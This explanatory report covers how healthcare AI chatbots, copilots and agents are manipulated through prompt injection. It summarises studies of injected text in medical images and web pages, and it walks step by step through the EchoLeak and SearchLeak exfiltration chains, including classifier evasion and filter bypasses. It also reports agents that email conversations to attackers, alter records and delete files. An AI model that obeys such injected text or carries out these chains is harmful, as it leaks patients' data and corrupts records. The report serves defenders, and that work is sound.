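# AI chatbots, copilots and agents in healthcare: how they are manipulated into harming their own systems, and how to limit the damage

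## What are these AI tools, and what can they read and do in a hospital?

AI assistants in healthcare are programs that answer patients, summarise charts, draft clinical notes or do office work such as booking appointments. Each is built on a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to write replies to the text it receives. To be useful in a hospital, an assistant also needs access to hospital systems, which can include email, patient records, scheduling and prescriptions. This access creates a security problem, because a person who controls some of the text an assistant reads, such as a letter or chat message, can sometimes steer what it does. The assistant may then disclose records, write false entries or trigger actions that nobody at the hospital wanted.

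How much harm a manipulated assistant can do depends on what it can read, write and send, which varies considerably among products on the market in 2026.

### A chatbot, a copilot and an agent

A chatbot answers a patient or a staff member in conversation. One example is Ask Emmie, which runs in Epic's patient portal, MyChart. Epic is the largest American vendor of electronic health records (EHRs), the software that holds patients' charts, orders and notes. Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, was the first to switch the chatbot on, in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), and Reid Health (2026) followed in May. Epic says the chatbot can refer to visit notes, lab results and past messages, among other things. According to Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a help page for patients,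 it can access only what the patient can already see in the portal, which is a useful limit. It mostly writes answers to the patient, with guidance on next steps such as scheduling. Fierce Healthcare also describes a newer arrangement in which Emmie talks with the patient before a visit and then helps to compile a list of topics for the physician, so a patient's typed words can influence what appears on a clinician's screen. So far, only one health system, Ochsner Health, and five physicians elsewhere use this arrangement, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026).

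The other tool that helps compile that list is Art, Epic's copilot for clinicians. A copilot is an assistant built into office or clinical software that works with the data its user can open. Art reads the patient's record and summarises it before the visit. During the visit it processes the conversation between patient and clinician, drafts the note and prepares other documentation for the clinician to review. In 2025 Epic also planned for Art to prepare orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. The summaries can include notes from other organisations that arrive through Care Everywhere, Epic's network for exchanging records. Clinicians seem to value these notes. In Epic's own survey, 68% of users said that summaries with such notes had shown them new information they would not have found otherwise. For security purposes, the notes are untrusted text,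 meaning any content that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. OpenAI has also connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's records, and TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* gives the example of a clinician asking which screenings a patient is due for.

An agent chooses and carries out several steps in other software, with little or no human action between them. PolyAI (2026), a vendor of conversational agents, announced in August that PDS Health was using its product across more than 1,100 dental and medical offices. The agent verifies patients' information, reads and changes appointments in Epic, and passes harder cases to staff through In Basket, Epic's internal inbox. Rescheduling went live in June 2026. These are the vendor's own claims, but this type of work is fairly common. MedCity News (2025) described agents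 from another vendor, Hyro, that schedule appointments, refill prescriptions and answer billing questions for Sutter. When a patient asks an agent like this for another day, it can move the appointment without any action by staff.

Vendors use "chatbot", "copilot" and "agent" inconsistently, and a product can change category without changing its name. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* calls the original August 2025 version of Emmie, which helped patients with scheduling and bills, an AI agent. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported a new capability that lets Emmie, Art and Penny (Epic's billing copilot) look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. A chatbot that can do this without a person confirming each step is an agent, regardless of what the vendor calls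 it.

### What happens inside

Suppose a patient asks a portal chatbot what her doctor said about her blood pressure at her last visit. The details vary by design, but the chatbot works roughly as follows.

The software around the model first assembles a text. It begins with the system prompt, standing instructions from the developer or the hospital (such as "answer only from this patient's chart") that the patient normally does not see. The patient's question comes next. The model has no memory of her chart, so in a step called retrieval, a search component finds relevant passages, such as the note from her last visit, and copies them in. Everything has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at one time. The model receives the system prompt, question and visit note as one long sequence, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information.

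The model then produces only text, so it cannot open a chart or move an appointment by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a preset format for other software to read, write or send something. For example, a tool call might name a function that finds free appointment slots and supply a clinic and a date. The other software runs the function and puts the result back into the context window. The model may then answer the patient or write another tool call. An agent is essentially this loop running several times.

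The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside data and tools, but it doesn't determine what those tools can do. In a conference debate reported in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026), Brendan Keeler of HTD Health said that "MCP is just an API", an ordinary interface through which one program sends requests to another. He argued that an agent connected this way gets only the functions that the EHR makes available. He added that software which operates the screens as a human user would can sometimes reach more of a workflow. That extra reach is useful to developers, but it also gives a security team reason to ask which method a product uses.

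The common standard for exchanging health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It divides a record into typed pieces, such as a patient, an appointment or a medication request. An organisation can then give a program a scope, which sets the parts of the records that the program may read or change. A scope can range from reading only appointments to reading and writing nearly everything.

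Finally, a tool's access depends on the account it runs under. Ask Emmie can open only what the patient could open, and a copilot only what the clinician could. An agent that works through a queue of documents overnight isn't acting for a logged-in user, so it commonly signs in through a service account, which is a login for software. It can then reach whatever the administrators have allowed that account to reach. *Epic UGM 2026*, from the consultancy Healthcare IT Leaders, warns that a poorly scoped service account can turn one error into a repeated one. Broad access also matters when an attacker causes the error.

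### How far deployment has gone

AI assistants that read and draft text are already common in American hospitals. Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, and by August its AI summaries for clinicians and nurses were running at more than 300 health systems. Both figures come from Epic, and the first presumably includes customers that use only one of its roughly 120 AI features.

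Agents are at an earlier stage. Epic's platform for building them, Agent Factory, lets a health system assemble an agent without writing code. The health system can also give the agent local policies and knowledge bases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026). Early adopters have the platform now, and it becomes generally available in 2027. One of those agents, at ECU Health, summarises requests to the patient transfer centre and saves 20 hours a week by Epic's estimate. Connections to other companies' software are on a similar timetable. Landi reported the launch of Connectors in October 2026, but Deans notes that Epic's own conference recap gives 2027 for the tools that link customer-built agents to outside products. Epic also intends to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027. The executive who announced this did not give a release month or specify which clinical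 or administrative functions the connections would open up.

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, which the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted for Imprivata. Of these leaders, 28% said their organisation had agents in production, 44% said it was piloting or testing them, and 21% said it planned to deploy them within a year. Separately, 72% reported deployments without formal IT approval.

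*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) gives the 72% figure for organisations where "AI tools or agents" go live without formal approval "at least occasionally". An organisation where a ward occasionally signs up for a transcription app without approval would count. The figure therefore doesn't show that 72% of health organisations have unapproved agents working in their records, although TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* comes close to that interpretation. The shares of organisations with agents in production and in pilots also happen to add up to 72%, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The 37% who described their way of giving agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved may be a better guide to how many organisations have weak control over agents.

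Other answers are harder to interpret. Respondents said that agents were used in 33% of clinical workflows and 37% of operational ones. The clinical figure looks too high if only 28% of organisations run agents in production, unless respondents counted pilots or the question went only to those who already had agents. Pennic and TechTarget also describe another result, 86%, differently. Pennic reports it as the share of leaders confident that they can fully control and govern what agents do, while TechTarget reports it as the share confident that they have or will soon have visibility into what agents do. Only 17% thought that their existing systems for managing identity and access would suffice without adaptation.

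Imprivata sells such systems. In March 2026, half a year before the survey came out, Imprivata (2026) launched a product that authenticates AI agents, restricts their access and monitors their activity. It therefore benefits commercially from a finding that hospitals lack control over agents' identities. The numbers may still be accurate, and the figure of 28% in production does not obviously promote the product, but there is no independent survey to check them against. The nearest comparison also comes from an identity-security vendor, Semperis, which surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that fewer than a third of the healthcare respondents were very confident of regaining control if an AI agent exposed administrators' credentials.

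### Acting against its own system

An assistant acts against its own system when it uses access that the organisation validly granted to do something the organisation did not want. For example, an agent may have permission to read charts and send messages. If a stranger's text leads it to send the stranger a chart, no access check fails, because the login and both permissions are genuine. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' concern about this kind of case, in which an outsider takes over a bot that works under a physician's supervision and uses it to look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems.

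Attackers usually manipulate these assistants through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or put it in something the assistant reads, such as a document, a message or a web page (indirect injection). *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions imported clinical notes as a possible carrier. It also uses the term "excessive agency" for permissions beyond what the application strictly needs. Excessive agency makes the damage worse, but an assistant can act against its system without it, because an agent whose job requires sending messages can still send the wrong one.

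Ordinary model error is also a serious hazard, but unlike manipulation, it can happen without anyone intending it. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, largely because chatbots can give false, misleading or biased information. A hospital can estimate how often such errors happen by testing the assistant on typical cases. But a low error rate on typical cases is little evidence that the assistant resists manipulation, because the attacker picks the case.

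A hospital can reset a stolen password to shut out an outsider who is logging in as someone else, but a reset doesn't help when an assistant has been manipulated, because the assistant is still using its own password.

Poisoned training data corrupts a model before the hospital starts using it. Goh and colleagues cite one experiment in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical content, and another in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Investigators may find it hard to tell this second kind of poisoning from prompt injection, because a trigger phrase in a letter and an injected instruction in a letter could look much alike in the logs. Goh and colleagues also warn that staff can mistake a defect from training for an attack on the running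 system. The remedies differ, because checking where a model and its data came from addresses poisoning but doesn't protect a sound model from malicious instructions in a letter it reads.

Bettelheim also reports worry about agents that take actions their operators never requested, with no outsider involved. This awkward case fits the definition too if the access was valid and the owner did not want the result.

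### The referral agent

The rest of this report uses an invented outpatient clinic with several specialties as its running example. Other practices and hospitals refer patients to the clinic by letter, sent by email or fax. Software turns the faxed pages into text, and a referral agent handles all the letters.

Suppose a letter asks for a cardiology appointment for a woman with palpitations. The agent reads the letter and searches the charts for her name and date of birth. It opens her chart, summarises the referral in a note, and books a free slot with a cardiologist. Then it sends the patient a message with the time and sends another message to the practice that referred her. Staff can see the note and the booking afterwards, but they do not approve the individual steps.

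The letters are untrusted text because people outside the clinic write them. The messages are an outbound channel, which is any way for data to leave. Other examples are an email, a link or an image that a program fetches from outside. Searching charts, writing notes, booking appointments and sending messages are tool calls, and all of them run through one service account.

That account can open 200,000 charts, although each letter normally requires only one. The clinic gave it access to all of them because it cannot know in advance which patient the next letter will concern. The agent uses the same account for every letter, whether it comes from a nearby practice or a sender the clinic has never dealt with.

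## How can text that an assistant reads take control of it?

The referral agent at the invented clinic receives a stranger's letter in the same sequence of text as the clinic's instructions. The software around the model cuts this sequence into tokens, short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until it has completed an answer or a tool call. Every token in the sequence can affect the result. A sentence on the second page of a letter can therefore have the same effect as a sentence in the system prompt if it looks enough like an instruction.

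Developers usually mark the parts of the sequence, for example where the system prompt ends and a document begins. These markers help, but they are also tokens, so they only change how likely the model is to produce each continuation. They can't prevent the model from acting on the text between them.

Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that they do this wherever the instructions came from. Referral letters are an awkward case because genuine ones also contain requests. If a practice requests an urgent cardiology appointment, the agent should book one, so it could not do its job if it ignored every request in a letter.

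### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a clinic's website has a box for a surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then reveal or alter every record it holds.

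Developers can prevent it with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so it treats anything in the slot as a name to look up, even if the visitor typed a valid command.

A language model has no such slot. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats this as the crucial difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He writes that inside a model there is only ever the "next token", so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Willison chose the name because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted content. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks the comparison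 is dangerous because it leads people with web security experience to expect a similar cure. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He fears that a similar wave of breaches could follow as companies build language models into most of their applications.

David C's argument is about current models, and he presents his conclusion only as likely. Nobody has shown that a model with an internal boundary is impossible. His argument also covers only the model itself. Ordinary software outside the model can still block a tool call, whatever text led the model to write it.

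### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. In broad terms, the training uses many examples of documents that contain a stray command, and rewards the model for carrying on with the original task. This makes the model less likely to write the tool call that an attacker wants.

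This training can only make the model less likely to obey a hostile instruction, because it adjusts the same next-token calculation and adds no separate check. The model has learned from a finite set of examples, while an attacker can phrase an instruction in an unlimited number of ways and keep the phrasing that works. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a letter that fails once may succeed when sent again. If each hostile letter had only a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 letters would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

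There is some evidence that models learn to trust some sources of text more than others, and that attackers can get around this ranking. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated copies of widely used software such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Attacks succeeded more often when the hostile text was in a tool's description or in a "skill" (a stored set of instructions for a recurring task) than when it was in the emails, messages and other content the agents worked on. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat such content as more external. If they are right, an attacker can improve the chance of success by moving the text to a source the model trusts more.

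### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the conversation itself. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to disregard its instructions and list every patient with an HIV diagnosis. On a patient portal, the attacker would first need an account, their own or a stolen one.

Indirect injection reaches the assistant through something it reads, such as a note imported from another hospital. When a clinician asks a documentation assistant to summarize the chart, the assistant reads a hostile passage in the note along with the rest of the chart. The clinician may never see the text that changed the answer.

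A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. A user might present a question as fiction or teaching material to get unsafe medical advice the model would otherwise refuse to give. If the chatbot has no tools, the only result is harmful text.

Writers disagree about how to classify direct injection. Goh and colleagues class it as prompt injection and treat jailbreaking as related but distinct. Willison classes tricking a model directly as jailbreaking, and reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He separates the two because developers who think they are the same tend to dismiss both as a way of embarrassing the model's vendor, and so overlook the danger to their own users. For a hospital, it is probably more useful to ask whose access the attacker gains. The user in the HIV example uses the assistant's access to obtain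 records that he has no right to open.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its authority can get the program to use that authority for them. For example, the sender of a referral letter has no login at the clinic, but if the letter leads the agent to send out a patient's chart, the sender has used the agent's authority.

In ordinary software, developers can fix this problem by making the program check each request against the rights of the person who made it. A language model's tool call is harder to check because it results from the whole sequence of tokens and doesn't record who wrote the sentence that prompted it. The clinic's systems can identify only the service account. This is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends that developers limit the damage instead of waiting for a complete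 fix.

He also estimates that damage as, at worst, whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the referral agent, this means a stranger could search every chart, write notes, book appointments and send messages in the clinic's name. An administrator can work this out from the list of permissions, without knowing how attackers word their text.

### Three conditions for data theft, and what they leave out

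Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: it has access to private data, reads untrusted text, and can send data out. The referral agent meets all three because it has access to charts, reads letters and sends messages. Even if it couldn't send messages, a tool that loads images from the web would meet the third condition, because the request for an image can carry data out.

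An assistant that lacks any one of the three can't be used for this kind of theft. Willison lists cases from April 2023 onwards in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, but each fix protects only that product. An organisation that connects one tool for reading charts, another for reading incoming mail and a third for sending messages can recreate the combination, even if each tool is harmless alone. Willison thinks the Model Context Protocol encourages this, because it makes tools from different sources easy to combine.

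The three conditions describe data theft, but a hospital can suffer serious harm without losing any data. Even if the clinic stopped the referral agent from sending messages, a hostile letter could still lead it to record an allergy that the patient doesn't have, leave a symptom out of the referral note or cancel someone's appointment. The attacker doesn't have to see any private data and needs to know only the patient's name and date of birth, so that the agent opens the right chart. Untrusted text plus permission to write is therefore enough to create a false record. Goh and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit such permissions to alter patient records and clinical documentation.

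The same two ingredients are enough to destroy data. In one scenario that Chen and colleagues built, an incoming email activated a skill that an attacker had tampered with earlier, and the agent deleted the user's files.

A false entry can also stay in the chart after the attack, where the next clinician, or the next assistant that summarises the chart, reads it as part of the record. A security team that checks only for the three conditions would consider the clinic's agent safe once it could no longer send anything, even though it could still corrupt records as easily as before.

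An assistant without write access can still mislead a clinician with a false answer if it reads untrusted text and the clinician relies on its output.

### Where text enters a health organisation

The table lists ten routes by which outside text can reach an assistant, and the people who could place it there.

| Route | Who could place text there |
|---|---|
| Portal messages | A patient, a relative with access to the account, or anyone who has stolen the login |
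| Referral letters | The referring practice, anyone who imitates it or has broken into its email, or a patient who carries the letter |
| Faxes | Anyone who has the fax number |
| Medical images | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who can alter the file on its way to the hospital or the model |
| Web pages | The page's owner, anyone who can post on it, or an intruder |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send an invitation to a staff member's address |
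| Links | Whoever wrote the link, or whoever controls the page it opens |
| Knowledge bases | Staff and contractors with editing rights, or the authors of any document that someone imports |
| Descriptions of third-party tools | The tool's supplier, or anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant has read and saved |

Letters, faxes and messages are probably the easiest routes for an attacker, who needs only an address or a number. They are also what organisations most want to automate. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), a British GP's article on healthcare agents, describes an agent that could process a practice's incoming correspondence, arrange investigations and schedule consultations. Armitage wrote it shortly after researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a single email could trigger without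 any click by the user. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents were much more vulnerable in email, messaging and calendar software than in payment, shopping and travel software, where they often ignored even obvious injections. This is a concern for hospitals because administrative agents work mostly with messages and appointments.

An attacker can also split an instruction across several routes. In another of the scenarios, an email added one harmless-looking item to a to-do list, a chat message added another, and a calendar note contained a request for the agent to work through the list. The agent changed an emergency contact to the attacker and then sent that contact money. Someone checking each item separately might have found nothing wrong.

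A link can bring text to an assistant through the page it leads to or through the address itself. Some assistants accept words in the address as though the user had typed them.

A knowledge base is a collection of documents, such as local policies or reference cases, that an assistant searches for its answers. An attacker can corrupt it by adding false content, even if that content contains no instructions. *How to make medical AI systems safer* (2025) tested this on systems that answer questions about chest X-rays by looking up stored images and reports. The most damaging attack added mismatched pairs of images and text that were plausible enough to get past conventional filters. Together, the attacks reduced the systems' F1 score, a measure of how well an answer matches the correct one, by up to 27.66%. Outsiders can seldom edit a hospital's knowledge base, but staff may import documents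 that outsiders wrote.

People rarely read tool descriptions, so an attack hidden in one is easy to miss. When an organisation connects a third-party tool, the supplier provides a short description of what it does, and the model reads this to decide when to use the tool. The supplier could change the description after the hospital has approved the tool. OpenClaw, an agent framework, was much more resistant to hostile tool descriptions than agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits.

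Some assistants have a stored memory of notes from earlier conversations. Hostile text that gets into these notes can take effect long after the original message, perhaps while the assistant is working for a different member of staff. An investigator who looked only at the conversation where the harm occurred wouldn't find the source.

### Hidden text in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested the image route in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, examining whether added text could make a model overlook a visible cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant tumours, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. In mid-2024 they asked several models to describe each image and fill in a template.

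The injected text told the model to report a healthy organ. The researchers placed it in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. In some versions the text was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, so a person would be unlikely to notice it. The researchers ran 594 attacks on four models, and a physician judged whether each answer missed the tumour.

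| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The effect is large for every model. The middle column also matters, because a model that misses 41% of visible tumours without an attack shouldn't be reading scans. Because the study included only 18 patients, it is better evidence that the attack works than of how often it would work in a hospital. Every image contained a cancer, so the study couldn't test whether injected text would make a model report a tumour that wasn't there.

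Hiding the text made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast considerably weakened the attack on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of tumours when the text was faint, compared with 69% when it was easy to see, and may have failed to read the faint text. Text in the preceding image did less harm overall but still had an effect, which matters for any assistant that carries material from one step to the next.

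The researchers also tried two simple defences. They added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of malicious content. For three of the four models, these defences didn't work, either alone or together. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

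The researchers altered the images themselves, whereas a real attacker would need access to a file before the model reads it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside providers on unprotected discs or through servers with varying levels of protection. If the model runs at an outside company, the file also has to travel there, and a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt that a clinician sends through a web page. These attacks all take more effort than sending a fax. Text prompts are vulnerable too. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.4% of simulated injections succeeded.

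The four models in the oncology study are now old. Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 100 surgical video clips and eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding or finding a gauze sponge. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 74% of the questions correctly without an attack, 26% when the written prompt contained an injection, and 22% when false text was visible throughout the clip. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 45% with the injected prompt and 50% with the visible text, and its answers occasionally included a warning that something in the video looked inconsistent.

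The video study also included clips without bleeding, which filled a gap left by the cancer images. When false text claimed that bleeding was present, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those clips fell from 90% to 67%, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL, an openly available model, fell from 70% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Writing out this reasoning made one model more resistant to the injected text and another less resistant. The text also distorted the intermediate assessments, so a clinician who read the reasoning as a check could find an orderly argument for the wrong conclusion.

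### Hostile web pages and medical agents

The oncology study measured wrong answers, but an agent can also take actions. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected seven models to a web search tool and an email server and asked them health questions that patients or clinicians might look up. In a closed test environment, the researchers mixed hostile pages into real search results they had saved in advance. They tried four attacks and ran each experiment three times.

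In the highest-profile result, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1 passed on false information 90% of the time, and the other models did so between 30% and 81% of the time. The false pages described invented products and services, such as a non-existent grant for families of children who need transplants, and the agent repeated what it had read. A person could make the same mistake. Repeating false claims from web pages is a real problem, but it is mostly not prompt injection in the strict sense, and a defence against injected instructions wouldn't solve it.

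The other three attacks did rely on instructions in the pages. Instructions to put a certain product at the top of the agent's recommendations worked in 7% to 36% of attempts, depending on the model. Instructions to include a malicious link in the agent's answer worked in 24% to 66% of attempts. The link opened a browser window that wouldn't close, but only if the user clicked it.

The most serious result is the theft of conversations, which meets all three of Willison's conditions. The page contained an instruction to email the agent's earlier conversation with the user to the attacker. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 complied in all 471 attacks. GPT-4o complied in 39%, GPT-4o mini in 34% and Llama 3.2 in 10%. These figures are for undefended agents, which could send email without asking the user to confirm and whose system prompt described the tools but included no warning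 about instructions in web pages.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that more capable models, and reasoning models in particular, are easier to exploit, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was often the most vulnerable, and the researchers think Llama 3.2 did well mainly because it was poor at following any instructions, including hostile ones. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, passed on false information and malicious links less often than GPT-4o. Differences in how the companies train their models could explain the pattern just as well as differences in capability.

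Newer agents are also vulnerable. Chen and colleagues tested agents running on models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 3,876 attack tasks in 14 fields. Indirect attacks succeeded in 55.7% of tasks against agents built with Google's development kit, the most vulnerable group. Against Claude Code, the most resistant agent, attacks succeeded in about a quarter of tasks. These percentages don't show whether agents have improved since 2025, because Qiu and colleagues used plain, fixed instructions, whereas Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure and drew on more than 200 strategies. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits frequently carried out the harmful action before refusing the request, so a refusal in the chat window doesn't prove that the agent did nothing.

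## How does one hostile message lead to a chain of actions?

A hostile message usually does little harm unless the assistant follows its instructions, finds something worth stealing or changing, and has a way to send or write the result. The people responsible for each part of the system may see only a minor weakness. For example, a web team might know that one of its servers will fetch an image from any address it receives. This hardly matters as long as outsiders can't put confidential data into the address. It matters more with an assistant that can search, write and send, because the assistant can use the result of each step in the next, such as by finding confidential data and then putting it into the address.

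In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in an EHR, the software gives the model its task and the complete history of the interaction at every turn. If an agent works this way, a hostile letter it reads at the first step is still in the model's input at the fifth, along with every chart the agent has opened since.

Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the copilot for Outlook, Teams and other office software, show such chains in detail. Microsoft has fixed both. Health organisations use Copilot, including the NHS, where a separate fault has been found.

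### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to open

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker only needed to send an employee an email. Outsiders couldn't use the organisation's Copilot, but Copilot searched employees' mailboxes for relevant passages, so an outsider's email could reach its context window. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it.

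The email first had to pass a classifier, a program that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as though they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently difficult to detect because they could easily be genuine instructions to a colleague.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It would probably retrieve a short message about one subject only when the employee asked about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and put their instructions in each section. A question about any of these topics could bring the hostile text into the context window.

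Once there, the text instructed Copilot to find the most sensitive information it could access and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation gets the model to use internal data. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, because Copilot was allowed to access the data and the sender was not.

The attack still needed a way to send the data out. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. An employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers used an image instead, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page. The request for the image would have delivered the stolen data as part of the image's address.

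The last obstacle was that the browser would fetch images only from a list of approved addresses. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch content from any address. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context window at that moment, including the conversation so far and any emails, files or chat messages that Copilot had retrieved. This was less than the employee's whole account, but losing it could still be serious in a hospital. For example, if a clinician had asked Copilot to summarise correspondence about a patient, the attacker could have taken that correspondence.

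*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, reports that Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June and said it had no evidence of real attacks. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the hostile email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image or link.

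Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application of this kind. On the day of disclosure, Willison described it as "an extended variant" of thefts already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak required no click from the user, which was an important advance for attackers, but it used a familiar combination of private data, hostile text and an outbound channel.

### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

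A year later, Dolev Taler of the security company Varonis found a different route into the enterprise version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses that began with a link.

Copilot's search page accepts a search phrase in its web address. Copilot should have used the phrase only as search terms, but it also followed any instructions in it. An attacker could write a link that opened the real Microsoft page and made Copilot search the victim's mailbox, without the victim typing anything. The attacker could send the link by email or any other messaging service, and tools that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it because it led to microsoft.com.

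The next weakness was timing. The instructions made Copilot include an image in its answer, with stolen data in the image's address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which operation happens first.

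The browser again accepted images only from approved addresses, including Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can look up an image from its web address. When the browser sent Bing the attacker's address, Bing's server tried to fetch the image and so delivered the data to the attacker. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets an organisation's server to make a request on their behalf.

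Taler says every link in the chain was necessary. Without the instruction in the web address, the attacker couldn't have put an image in the answer. Without the timing flaw, Microsoft's safeguard would have neutralised the image, and without Bing, the browser wouldn't have loaded it.

His demonstration copied the subject line of an email, which can contain a security code for logging in to another service. The attack could also reach email contents, calendar entries, meeting notes, and shared files that the victim had permission to open. The SearchLeak attacker could choose what to search for, whereas the theft in EchoLeak depended on what Copilot had retrieved for the employee's own question.

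Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. It states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem, that customers need to do nothing, and that nobody is known to have exploited it. Taler had found a similar flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the same method worked against the enterprise product, which was supposed to have extra safeguards.

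### Why the severity scores differ

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak 9.3. Microsoft gives SearchLeak 6.5, a medium score, but rates it "critical" on its own scale. The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's lower CVSS score to the click it required.

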